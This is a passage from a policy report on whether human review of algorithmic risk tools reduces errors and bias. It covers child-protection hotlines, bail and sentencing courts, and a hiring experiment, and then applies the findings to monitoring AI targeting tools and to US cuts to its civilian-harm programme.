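An army could do much of this research with its own staff and old cases whose outcomes it knows. It could randomly assign analysts either to approve the software's labels or to form their own view first. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, detecting an increase from 44 to 60 per cent in the share of wrong labels that analysts catch would require roughly 150 wrong labels, and so about 3,000 cases, for each design. At five minutes a case, ten analysts per design could finish in 25 hours each, though a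 reliable answer would require more analysts if their individual performance differs a lot.

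## Child protection and the courts: does human review reduce bias?

Human reviewers may catch more of a machine's mistakes for one group of people than for another. To measure this, researchers need the machine's advice, the reviewer's decision, the outcome, and the group of the person affected. Armed forces do not publish such records, but some American child protection agencies and courts have let researchers study theirs. Mistakes there can also do serious harm, since a social worker may put a family through a frightening and needless investigation or leave a child in danger by wrongly dismissing a report.

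Most of these studies measure bias as a gap between groups, such as the difference between the percentages of Black and white children whose families an agency investigates. A gap does not prove unfairness, because one group may face more danger, for example from poverty. An agency could also close a gap by ignoring children who need help.

### A risk score on a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, state law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. About 13.5 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but around half of the reports involve a Black child.

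The first version of the tool predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate, and whether the child would go into foster care within two years if it did (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). The tool turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score for any child in the report. Later versions predict only removal from the home. They use county records such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail, but not race.

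A hotline worker takes the call, looks through the family's records and forms a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report and the tool's score and makes the final decision. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence their conclusions.

For most reports, staff can disregard the score. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes separate rules for very high and very low scores. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, staff see a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. If the score is low and there are no young children, the notice recommends against investigating, but staff can investigate without anyone's approval. The tool is therefore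 a decision aid for most families, but closer to a human-on-the-loop design for those with the highest scores.

### Staff and the miscalculated scores

For more than a year, a technical fault caused the tool to miss parts of some families' histories, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for about 11,800 reports from 2015 to 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the actions they had taken.

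Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked as high-risk, but 57 per cent of those it should not have marked. They therefore overrode 43 per cent of the wrong flags and fewer than 34 per cent of the right ones. This shows some ability to tell them apart, but staff still accepted most of the wrong flags. (Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score just below the cut-off is still high.)

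Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Staff seem to have found real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

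Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so this was a fairly mild test. Some scores also differed because the county learned more about a family after the call. If an investigation produced the new information, the recalculated score would be higher partly because staff had investigated, making them look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this later information affected the scores less than the fault did.

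They suggest that staff caught errors because they could hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The reviewers of the Minab school had less chance of catching the mistake if they checked the target against the database that contained it. Hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

Hotline workers' experience will be lost as they leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than senior workers did. This doesn't show that the newer workers were wrong more often, because senior workers investigated far more families and some of those investigations may have been unnecessary. But it suggests that a test of oversight in a tool's first year may not predict how oversight will work in its tenth.

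### The racial gap with and without staff

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone and the county investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They first reported that staff had reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

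| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff using the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, but almost the same gap as staff had before they used it. The finding is therefore a good argument against automating the decision, but only weak evidence that the tool made staff fairer.

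The tool-only policy is also somewhat unrealistic, because the county would have investigated about 59 per cent of these children under it, while staff investigated 47 per cent. A county with limited staff would have had to set a stricter cut-off. If it had investigated only the children in the tool's highest category, it would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. In their original analysis, Cheng and colleagues found a smaller gap for staff than for the tool at every cut-off they tried, so this result does not depend on choosing 15 as the cut-off.

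The gap can also shrink when staff disagree with the tool for reasons unrelated to good judgement. In the original data, staff departed from the tool's hypothetical decision for about 36 per cent of children in each group. If they had instead reversed a random 36 per cent of its decisions in each group, both groups' investigation rates would have moved towards 50 per cent. The 20-point gap would then have shrunk to less than 6 points, which is smaller than the 9-point gap staff actually produced. Their response to the miscalculated scores shows that staff did not choose at random, but the size of the gap alone is not enough to distinguish careful review from random reversals.

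The accuracy figures are inconclusive. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and staff for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. The measure counts an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or was reported again, but staff said they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. Staff also pointed out that divorced parents sometimes report each other out of spite.

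Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 hotline workers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave poorer families higher scores because they used public services, which leave records, while richer families went to private therapists. In one case, a child had a score of 20 but was already in custody, so the worker saw no point in investigating and wanted to close the report. Some workers also took into account that some people report Black families too readily. Others said they never considered race, and one supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome".

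Workers regularly asked each other about difficult reports, sometimes over the cubicle walls. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this helped correct individual biases. But the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and by then staff were using a newer version of the tool.

### When limiting discretion narrowed the gap

Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with what it replaced, using 79,725 reports made between 2010 and 2019. They found that the gap in investigations was 10.9 points before the county introduced the tool and fell by 3.3 points afterward. Among reports with high scores, the gap was 9.2 points after adjusting for differences between the reports, and it fell by 6 points. In this group, the county usually investigated unless a supervisor objected.

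This complicates the case for staff discretion. Before the tool, staff were less likely to investigate a white family than a Black family with a similar high score. The high-risk notice made it harder to dismiss such reports, and the results suggest that it led staff to investigate cases of white children in danger whom they would previously have missed. For every 1,000 reports, the number that staff dismissed but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months fell from 15 to 12 for white families and from 30 to 27 for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common in both groups, so the county did not narrow the gap simply by making worse decisions.

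Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county and disclose interests in a data consulting company. The study is also a comparison over time, so other changes in the county could explain part of the result. The overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and later widened again, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. Stapleton and colleagues found a drop of only 0.7 points, but they counted children rather than reports and their data began in 2015.

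A randomised experiment elsewhere avoids some of these problems. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied child protection workers who had access to a risk score for some reports but not others, and found that access reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, and that the workers had no default to follow. Information can therefore help even without a default. However, only about 4 per cent of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the result on race is less certain than the random design might suggest.

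### Judges who departed from the score

In Kentucky, a risk score came with a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants before trial without requiring money as bail. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reported that the release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

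The economist Alex Albright studied how judges' use of a score affected the racial gap in bail decisions. According to Cheng and colleagues, the gap was wider when judges used the score than when they had decided alone, and wider than it would have been if they had followed its recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, and that judges in whiter counties followed them more.

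The first reason is easy to recognise as bias. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same score and the tool recommends releasing all of them. If judges release 80 of the white defendants and 70 of the Black ones, review has created a ten-point gap that was not in the recommendations. The second reason is harder to detect because auditing judges one at a time would not reveal it. The statewide gap would widen if the judges who ignored the recommendations worked where more of the defendants were Black, even if every judge treated Black and white defendants identically.

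Virginia gave judges risk scores when they sentenced people for certain crimes. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), detected neither a gain in public safety nor a fall in imprisonment. An abstract for a talk on the study, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), mentions racial disparities in the score and in how judges applied it.

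The judges tended to depart from the tool by being lenient towards young defendants, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Young defendants tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more, so this leniency cancelled some of the tool's expected benefit. Many people would still think the judges were right. The score measured the chance of another crime, while the judges also had to decide how much punishment someone deserved. Deciding whether an attack is proportionate calls for a similar judgement.

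Judges may also consider how a decision could affect them. A judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a violent crime, while few people will learn that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them. A judge who worries about this may reject a sound recommendation to release someone.

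### Fair and discriminatory advice

The court and hotline studies had to use the tools the agencies had bought. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built two tools of its own. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested them on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

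First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would add well and who would repay generously. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or no model at all. The researchers told people in the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

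The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women and Germans. The fair AI removed their preference for women but did not reduce their preference for Germans. The generic AI led them to favour men instead of women, even though the researchers had warned them.

The AI had this effect even though people chose an applicant only about 55 per cent of the time when its advice clearly favoured that applicant. A weak influence can still do a lot of harm if it always pushes in the same direction. If it raises a man's chance of being chosen over an equally good woman from 50 to 55 per cent, women lose 500 jobs over 10,000 such choices. A reviewer who often rejects the AI's advice can therefore still pass on its bias.

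People's own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they used either AI or none. This reduces the concern that prejudiced people would use fair advice to discriminate more precisely, but it also means that a fair tool did not make them set their prejudices aside. The choices were simpler than real hiring and lending, and nobody had to justify them to a rejected applicant. In interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

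### Does oversight give cover to bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Green therefore warns that if lawmakers assume oversight works, they will approve tools they would otherwise reject, and the officials and companies responsible for a flawed tool can blame the employee who made the final decision.

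Green would therefore move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one for this decision is appropriate at all and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this rule, an agency could not answer evidence of bias just by promising that a person will check every output.

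Cheng and colleagues reply that in Allegheny, staff decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone, and they warn against broad generalisations about people and AI. Their reply weakens Green's first objection more than the proposal. If oversight works in one office and fails in another, that is a good reason to ask each agency for evidence about its own oversight.

Another reply is that oversight has a purpose even when reviewers miss errors. *Better Together* (Corrêa et al., 2025) discusses the argument that oversight supports accountability by making particular people responsible. This is useful if those people have the time, information and authority to refuse, but otherwise it mainly determines who gets blamed.

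A harder problem for Green's rule is that the human process an algorithm replaces never had to meet the same burden of proof. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before Allegheny introduced its tool, staff were roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black family than a white one whose children faced similar danger, and that the gap afterwards was about 6 to 7 points. Waiting years for proof would have left the larger gap in place. The fairest version of Green's rule would therefore compare the proposed tool and its reviewers with current practice, rather than require them to be free of bias.

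An agency also cannot easily prove that its staff will oversee a tool well until some of them have used it. One option, based on Grimon and Mills's experiment, is to give staff the tool for a random selection of cases and compare the results before deciding whether to adopt it everywhere.

### Why review helped in some places

Whether human review reduced bias depends on what it is compared with. An office's decisions can appear less biased than the algorithm's recommendations alone, but no less biased than the office's own earlier decisions.

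| Setting | Gap compared with the machine alone | Gap compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Smaller | Slightly smaller, or about a third smaller |
| Kentucky bail | Larger | Larger |
| Generic AI, Italy and Germany | Probably smaller, since people followed it only weakly | Reversed on gender, and against Italians |
| Fair AI, Italy and Germany | Larger on nationality | Gone on gender, no smaller on nationality |

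Access to independent evidence probably explains much of Allegheny's success. Hotline staff had information from the call and knew that families who use public services leave more records. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, so they had no new evidence to correct it with. They could disagree with it only by weighing those facts differently, which left plenty of room for their own preferences.

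Independent evidence is not enough to reduce bias, though. Kentucky's judges could also consider facts that the score left out, but they used their discretion more harshly against Black defendants. In Allegheny, a second person reviewed every recommendation, and overriding a high-risk notice required a supervisor to document the reason. These checks may have limited individual prejudice, but nobody has tested them separately, and the two places differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that they did.

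It also mattered which decision the default favoured and how easily people could override it. Allegheny made it harder to dismiss a child with a high score, which protected white children whom staff had been overlooking. In Kentucky the default favoured release, but judges could easily depart from it. Making a default harder to override helps only if the tool is more accurate than the people using it, or if its accuracy is more even across groups. If the Allegheny tool had made every decision, the decisions would have shown the full racial gap in its recommendations.

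### What carries over to armed conflict

The tendency to rate people as more dangerous because there is more data on them is likely to carry over to military decisions. In Allegheny, workers thought that poor families had high scores partly because the county held more data on them. An army may hold more phone records and video from one district than another. If its software treats each suspicious trace as evidence, people in the heavily watched district will have higher scores even if they are no more likely to be fighters. An analyst who knows this can correct for it, as hotline staff tried to. But many analysts work far from the district and do not speak its language, so they may not recognise that an informant's report comes from one side of a family feud.

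Outcomes are much harder to learn in war than in child protection. An investigator visits the family within weeks and can discover that the report was false, whereas an army may not check whom a strike killed, as the Israeli officers described. Even in Allegheny, hotline staff did not usually hear what happened to the families they referred for investigation, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Researchers, however, could link the records afterwards.

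An army should be most careful about copying the default on high scores. An unnecessary investigation can harm a family, but the agency can close the case, while nobody can undo a strike. A more useful default for an army would protect civilians, for example by suspending a strike when software finds signs of a school. This rule would also limit the effect of an officer's prejudice, since it would apply equally to schools in every district.

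Military hierarchy may make reviewers' bias worse. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account of the Italian and German experiment, reports that overseers often go along with an AI's bias when it fits their organisation's norms and aims. If commanders want more targets, or already regard all the young men in a town as suspects, an analyst who agrees with them will find the software's errors convincing.

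The child protection evidence applies more directly to humanitarian aid. An agency that scores households by need can visit a sample, including some with low scores, and correct its mistakes by sending help later. It can also compare staff decisions for displaced families and long-term residents. Its records may err in the opposite direction from the hotline's, because a family that has never registered with anyone leaves little data and may look less needy than it is. A local worker who knows that such a family is sleeping in a half-built house has the kind of independent evidence that Allegheny's staff used.

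## Monitoring and human input over a tool's life

A tool that works well when an army adopts it can become dangerous without any change to its code, because fighting moves to a new region, families shelter in buildings that soldiers have left, and its data gets older. The Minab entry, for example, was probably accurate when someone first typed it in. Checks therefore have to continue from the decision to build a tool until its retirement, and they require staff to carry them out and records of what went wrong. The United States began building up that staff and those records under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, then cut most of that work in 2025.

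### When to check, and who checks

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe a cycle that a NATO research group adopted. It runs from design through testing, training and mission planning to the mission itself, then a debrief whose findings feed into the next design. Law, policy and organisational culture shape every stage, and people can exert control at each one. A commander who has no time to step in during an attack can still decide beforehand where, when and for what purpose staff may use the tool.

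The group lists six things a person needs in order to have control: a real choice of actions, a way to change what the system does, enough time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into different roles. Real-time overseers correct single outputs. Systemic overseers study many cases together and can have the tool retrained or the office reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a mistaken report on one patient, while a safety officer watches for drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change. They stress that oversight does not happen by itself, so somebody has to assign these roles to particular people.

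The NATO cycle is the better guide to timing, although it has no stage for retirement. Gaube and colleagues' scheme is better at revealing tasks that nobody has been assigned. At Minab, an analyst noticed that one entry was wrong, but apparently nobody was responsible for finding out why corrections failed to reach the target database. Neither scheme gives an error rate at which an army should stop using a tool. Boardman and McNeish leave blanks such as "[sufficient time]" for each project to fill in. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harm decreases, which an army can't know unless it investigates harm.

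### Before anyone relies on it

Suppose an army is considering software that labels buildings in satellite images as military or civilian. Before it commissions the software, analysts should count the mistakes they make now and find the causes. Specialists in civilian harm can contribute past investigations, and people from the region can explain which mistakes outsiders tend to make. If most wrong identifications come from outdated records, faster labelling will not help, and the army should drop the project and repair the records. If it goes ahead, it will need the original count to judge whether the software improved anything.

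The specification then turns general aims into requirements that testers can check. Boardman and McNeish's sample requirements include enough time for a trained person to understand the situation and act, and a way to limit the system by time, area or type of action. For the building software, this could mean that reviewers see the newest image and its date, have at least ten minutes for each building, and can switch the software off for one district. Designers could test whether ten minutes is enough by having trial users work through a simulation. If the users still miss obvious schools, the designers should change the display or allow more time before the project continues.

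Local knowledge matters most for data and labels. An analyst abroad may mistake a walled compound for a barracks in a valley where every family has a wall. Teachers, health workers and aid agencies can correct such mistakes, but they need to know how the army will use their information, because a list of clinics could help an attacker, as in Syria. The developers should measure the age of each record, the amount of data from each district, and how often two people independently give the same building the same label. If two local experts disagree about a fifth of the buildings in a district, the software shouldn't label any buildings there.

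The testers should not work for the developer, and they should report errors by place and by type of building. Suppose the software mislabels 50 of 1,000 buildings in a test, including ten of the 40 clinics. A commander told only that it is 95 per cent accurate would not know that it gets one clinic in four wrong. A result like that should keep the software out of use even if the average meets the target. Boardman and McNeish also want tests of the people and the software together, and new tests whenever someone links the software to another system.

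Lawyers reviewing a new weapon need these results too. Legal review should also cover software that only advises, because its errors can lead to unlawful attacks even though armies might not treat it as a weapon. The lawyers should approve a particular use rather than the software in general. They should refuse approval if the software's categories don't match the legal ones, for example if "military" includes police stations.

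Training should test whether each team can catch the software's errors. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the US Joint Special Operations Command had developed its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. Trainers could plant wrong labels in these rehearsals and count how many the team catches. A team that misses too many should train again before it works on real targets.

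### Measures during use

When the software is first deployed, staff can run it alongside their existing method for a few weeks without acting on its output. If it performs worse than it did in testing, the army should postpone its introduction. Once the software is in use, several measures can help staff detect problems, though each can also be misleading.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead | What to do |
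|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate by place and group | One district or type of building has far more errors | Small groups give uncertain rates | Stop using the tool for that district or type |
| Age of records | Targets rest on records older than the last known change nearby | A new entry may copy an old one | Suspend those targets until someone checks them |
| Override rate | A sudden rise or fall | Good and bad offices can have the same rate | Plant errors to find the cause |
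| Share of planted errors caught | Lower than in training | Planted errors may be easier than real ones | Stop the team's approvals until it passes again |
| Review time per case | Shorter than a proper check took in training | Extra minutes with no new evidence achieve little | Limit the number of cases per shift |
| Harm reports matched to recommendations | Reports cluster around one version or data source | Areas with few outside observers look safe | Suspend that version or source |

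The army should set the limits before the fighting. The power to enforce them should go to someone whose commander does not judge them by the number of targets. Limits matter most when staff run out of targets, and the Israeli officer B. said that staff lowered Lavender's threshold when that happened.

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and the easiest to misread. In the invented example below, each of three offices receives 1,000 recommendations and rejects 20, an override rate of 2 per cent.

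| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful staff | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor software, hurried staff | 100 | 15 | 5 | 85 |
| Poor software, staff who reject at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 98 |

A commander who sees only the rate cannot tell these offices apart. Testing each office with 50 planted errors would reveal the difference. The careful staff would catch about 45, the hurried staff seven or eight, and the staff who reject at random only one.

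### An invented case of drift

Suppose the army tested the building software on a plain, where military stores have walls and farmhouses do not. The fighting then moves into hills where almost every house has a wall. The software has not changed, but walls no longer distinguish stores from homes. The reviewers do not know the hills, so they catch a smaller share of its errors.

| Each week | On the plain | In the hills |
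|---|---|---|
| Buildings labelled military | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong labels | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers reject | 6 | 12 |
| Right labels that reviewers reject | 4 | 2 |
| Override rate | 5% | 7% |
| Wrong labels that reviewers approve | 4 | 28 |

The number of homes that pass review as military targets is now seven times as high, while the override rate has risen by only two percentage points. A supervisor might even take that rise as a sign that staff are being more careful.

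An independent team could detect the problem by checking 40 randomly chosen military labels a week against new images and local contacts. On average, it would find two errors a week on the plain and eight in the hills. If the software were suspended whenever the team found six or more errors in a week, there would be a false alarm on the plain about once in 70 weeks. In the hills, the chance of suspending the software would be about 84 per cent in the first week and about 97 per cent within two weeks.

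By the end of that first week, though, reviewers would already have approved about 28 homes as targets. It would be safer to treat the tool as new after the move and not act on its labels until it has passed a test in the hills. A teacher from one of the villages could have warned about the walls before the software labelled anything. Boardman and McNeish recognise that armies may have to redesign and retest systems quickly in the field, and think this will be difficult during an operation. It is easier to stop using the tool than to retest it, as long as staff can still do the work by hand.

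### After a strike

Investigating a strike should reveal errors that everyone missed beforehand. Investigators need people who know the area, and they need to hear from survivors, who can say who lived in a building and since when. The *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), from the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War), includes a case study of Central Command's first interview under the 2022 plan with a person harmed in a US operation. The Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office for reducing civilian harm, helped the command assess whether the person was a civilian, advised it on questioning someone who had been through trauma, and put it in touch with aid groups.

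To learn about the software, investigators then have to match each case of harm to what the software recommended. Suppose it suggested 300 of 1,000 strikes, and investigators confirm civilian harm in 12 of those 300 (4 per cent) and in 14 of the other 700 (2 per cent). Staff may have used the software mostly in crowded towns, so the comparison should cover strikes on similar places. If the gap remains, staff should stop using the software for those places and look for the cause.

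In a large war there may be too many strikes to examine one by one. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, studied this problem for the Center and concluded that armies may need to estimate harm for a whole area instead. That may be the only practical way to get a total, but investigators can't match an estimate for a whole city to individual recommendations, so they should still examine a random sample of strikes in detail.

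The US military has had little such feedback from Iran. In an exchange published by her office, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, whether it had investigated the public claims of civilian harm, and he answered, "We have not." The Miami Herald reports that Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran, compared with one official investigation. Some of those records may be mistaken or describe Israeli strikes, but the military would have to investigate them to find out.

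Feedback can also come too late. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) covers the Pentagon's count for 2025, which excludes US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The two deadly Yemen strikes took place in spring 2025, but the count came out only in August 2026. Developers who retrain a model every few weeks would have replaced it many times before they learned of those deaths.

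When developers update a tool, testers should use the old cases as well as the new ones, because a model that has learned to recognise hill villages may have become worse at recognising villages on the plain. Every recommendation should include the version number of the tool that produced it. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether an update removed a fault or introduced it.

An army should retire a tool when its data source is no longer available, when nobody left on the staff can check its output, or when updates repeatedly fail to reduce the harm. Civilian-harm specialists should help make this decision, because the staff who rely on the tool will be reluctant to give it up. The army should keep the logs for later investigations. It should also remove or recheck any labels the tool has passed to other databases, because they can otherwise stay on a target list for years with nobody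 responsible for them.

### The American plan of 2022

In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. ProPublica reports that this strike and a New York Times investigation of other air strikes led to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Pentagon released a year after the strike. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. It covered military operations in general rather than AI, but an army needs much of what the plan created to check an AI tool. The Inspector General's findings, the Center's annual report and Senate testimony show what happened to the plan.

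| What the plan created | How it could help check an AI tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Center of Excellence | Training, advice and lessons from past harm | Staff fell from about 40 to 9 during 2025 |
| Red team training, for staff who challenge a plan from outside | Independent arguments against a proposed target | The Army stopped paying for instructors |
| Civilian-harm staff at the regional commands | Knowledge of how people live near a target | Most left or moved; Central Command kept one |
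| A shared database of civilian harm | Matching harm to recommendations | The Army stopped funding it before its launch |
| A steering committee of senior officials | Authority to fix faults that keep recurring | No meetings after December 2024, as of September 2025 |

The plan had some problems before the cuts. The DoD Inspector General judged that by February 2025 more than half of the objectives were mostly complete but none were finished. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and it relied on offices to report their own progress. Users who tested the database found it unusable, although it was officially on schedule. The military also never set a standard for how certain staff must be before they treat a target as positively identified. Just Security notes that many of these findings match what the Center for Civilians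 in Conflict, an advocacy group, had found under the previous administration.

The Pentagon also did not measure whether the plan protected anyone. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. It recommended setting goals for the plan's effect and ways to measure it, but the Pentagon disagreed. This refusal later hurt the plan's defenders, who could describe the work but had no figures for how many lives it had saved.

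### What the cuts removed

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the heads of the military commands three options: cut 65 per cent of the civilian-harm staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine commanders chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything. The Army's civilian leadership wanted to abolish the programme, and the DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon's acting head of policy had also proposed options for closing or sharply reducing the Center. In March, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*, by Ismay and Khan, reported that staff at the Pentagon's civilian-harm office and the Center had learned that both would close. The Center survived in reduced form because federal law requires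 one. By the time the war with Iran began, the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff had shrunk from just under 200 to around two dozen, some of them part-time.

Central Command had warned in a memo, quoted by Defense One, of "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness". Other officials told the Inspector General that misidentified targets also waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties. A letter from senators, published by Senator Luján's office (2026), lists specific losses, including the civilian-harm specialists who had worked on target-development teams. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials believe the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed.

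The military also became worse at receiving reports of harm. After the US attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way of handling such reports, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon redirected Airwars to the Center. Officials told The Intercept that the Center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

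The Pentagon denies that it has broken the law. Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, wrote to the Inspector General in December 2025 that the Center still had full-time staff and that the department had appointed the official the law requires. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Inspector General replied that the appointed official must also oversee a working policy, and that the Center has specific duties to perform. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Center's former head of harm assessments called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash".

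General Alexus Grynkewich, who leads European Command and had earlier co-written a paper praising the programme, told senators that the cuts had not limited his ability to prevent civilian harm. Deccan Chronicle's *US general tells lawmakers military has ‘robust standards’ for reducing civilian harm* quotes him as saying that staff update their images and their understanding of a target. But Central Command, not European Command, ran the campaign against Iran, and outdated information apparently led to the strike on the school.

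The cuts did not create the error at Minab. The entry was out of date before the plan existed and remained uncorrected while the programme had most of its staff. A red team might have questioned the target in the last days before the war, but there is no way to know. The 153 civilian deaths in 2025 do not establish the effect of the cuts either, because the number of strikes and the rules for them also changed, as they had in Somalia.

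The programme may partly return. In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff, which would make it easier to work with the Navy and Air Force. Defense One reports that the same commanders supported the idea. But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on protecting civilians at NATO headquarters, held by a group it had helped found, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

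### Did AI take over the work of nine people?

In July 2026 the news site Truthout published *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). According to its subheading, the team at Central Command, which was running the war with Iran, had fallen from ten people to one. The staff cuts and the use of AI are both real, but they concern different organisations. Readers could easily miss this and conclude that software was now doing the work of the other nine people.

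Zhang relied on The Intercept's article from the same day, which cites Cooper for the cut at Central Command. At a Senate hearing, Senator Mark Kelly asked Cooper whether the team had gone from ten people to one, and Cooper said "Yes, sir", according to the transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, from Kelly's office. The memo that Defense One quotes gives a full staff of 16 and a working minimum of nine, so the cut may have been larger. Cooper said that the nine people cut from the team now worked in other roles at the command, that "dozens, if not hundreds" of people shared the task, and that preventing civilian harm had become part of the culture. He did not say that AI had replaced anyone.

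Cooper's answer could be right, because people who care about civilians can do a lot of good inside a targeting team. But Kelly asked twice what the nine had done in their old jobs, and Cooper didn't name a specific task. When everyone shares a duty, each person may leave it to someone else, as perhaps happened with the Minab entry.

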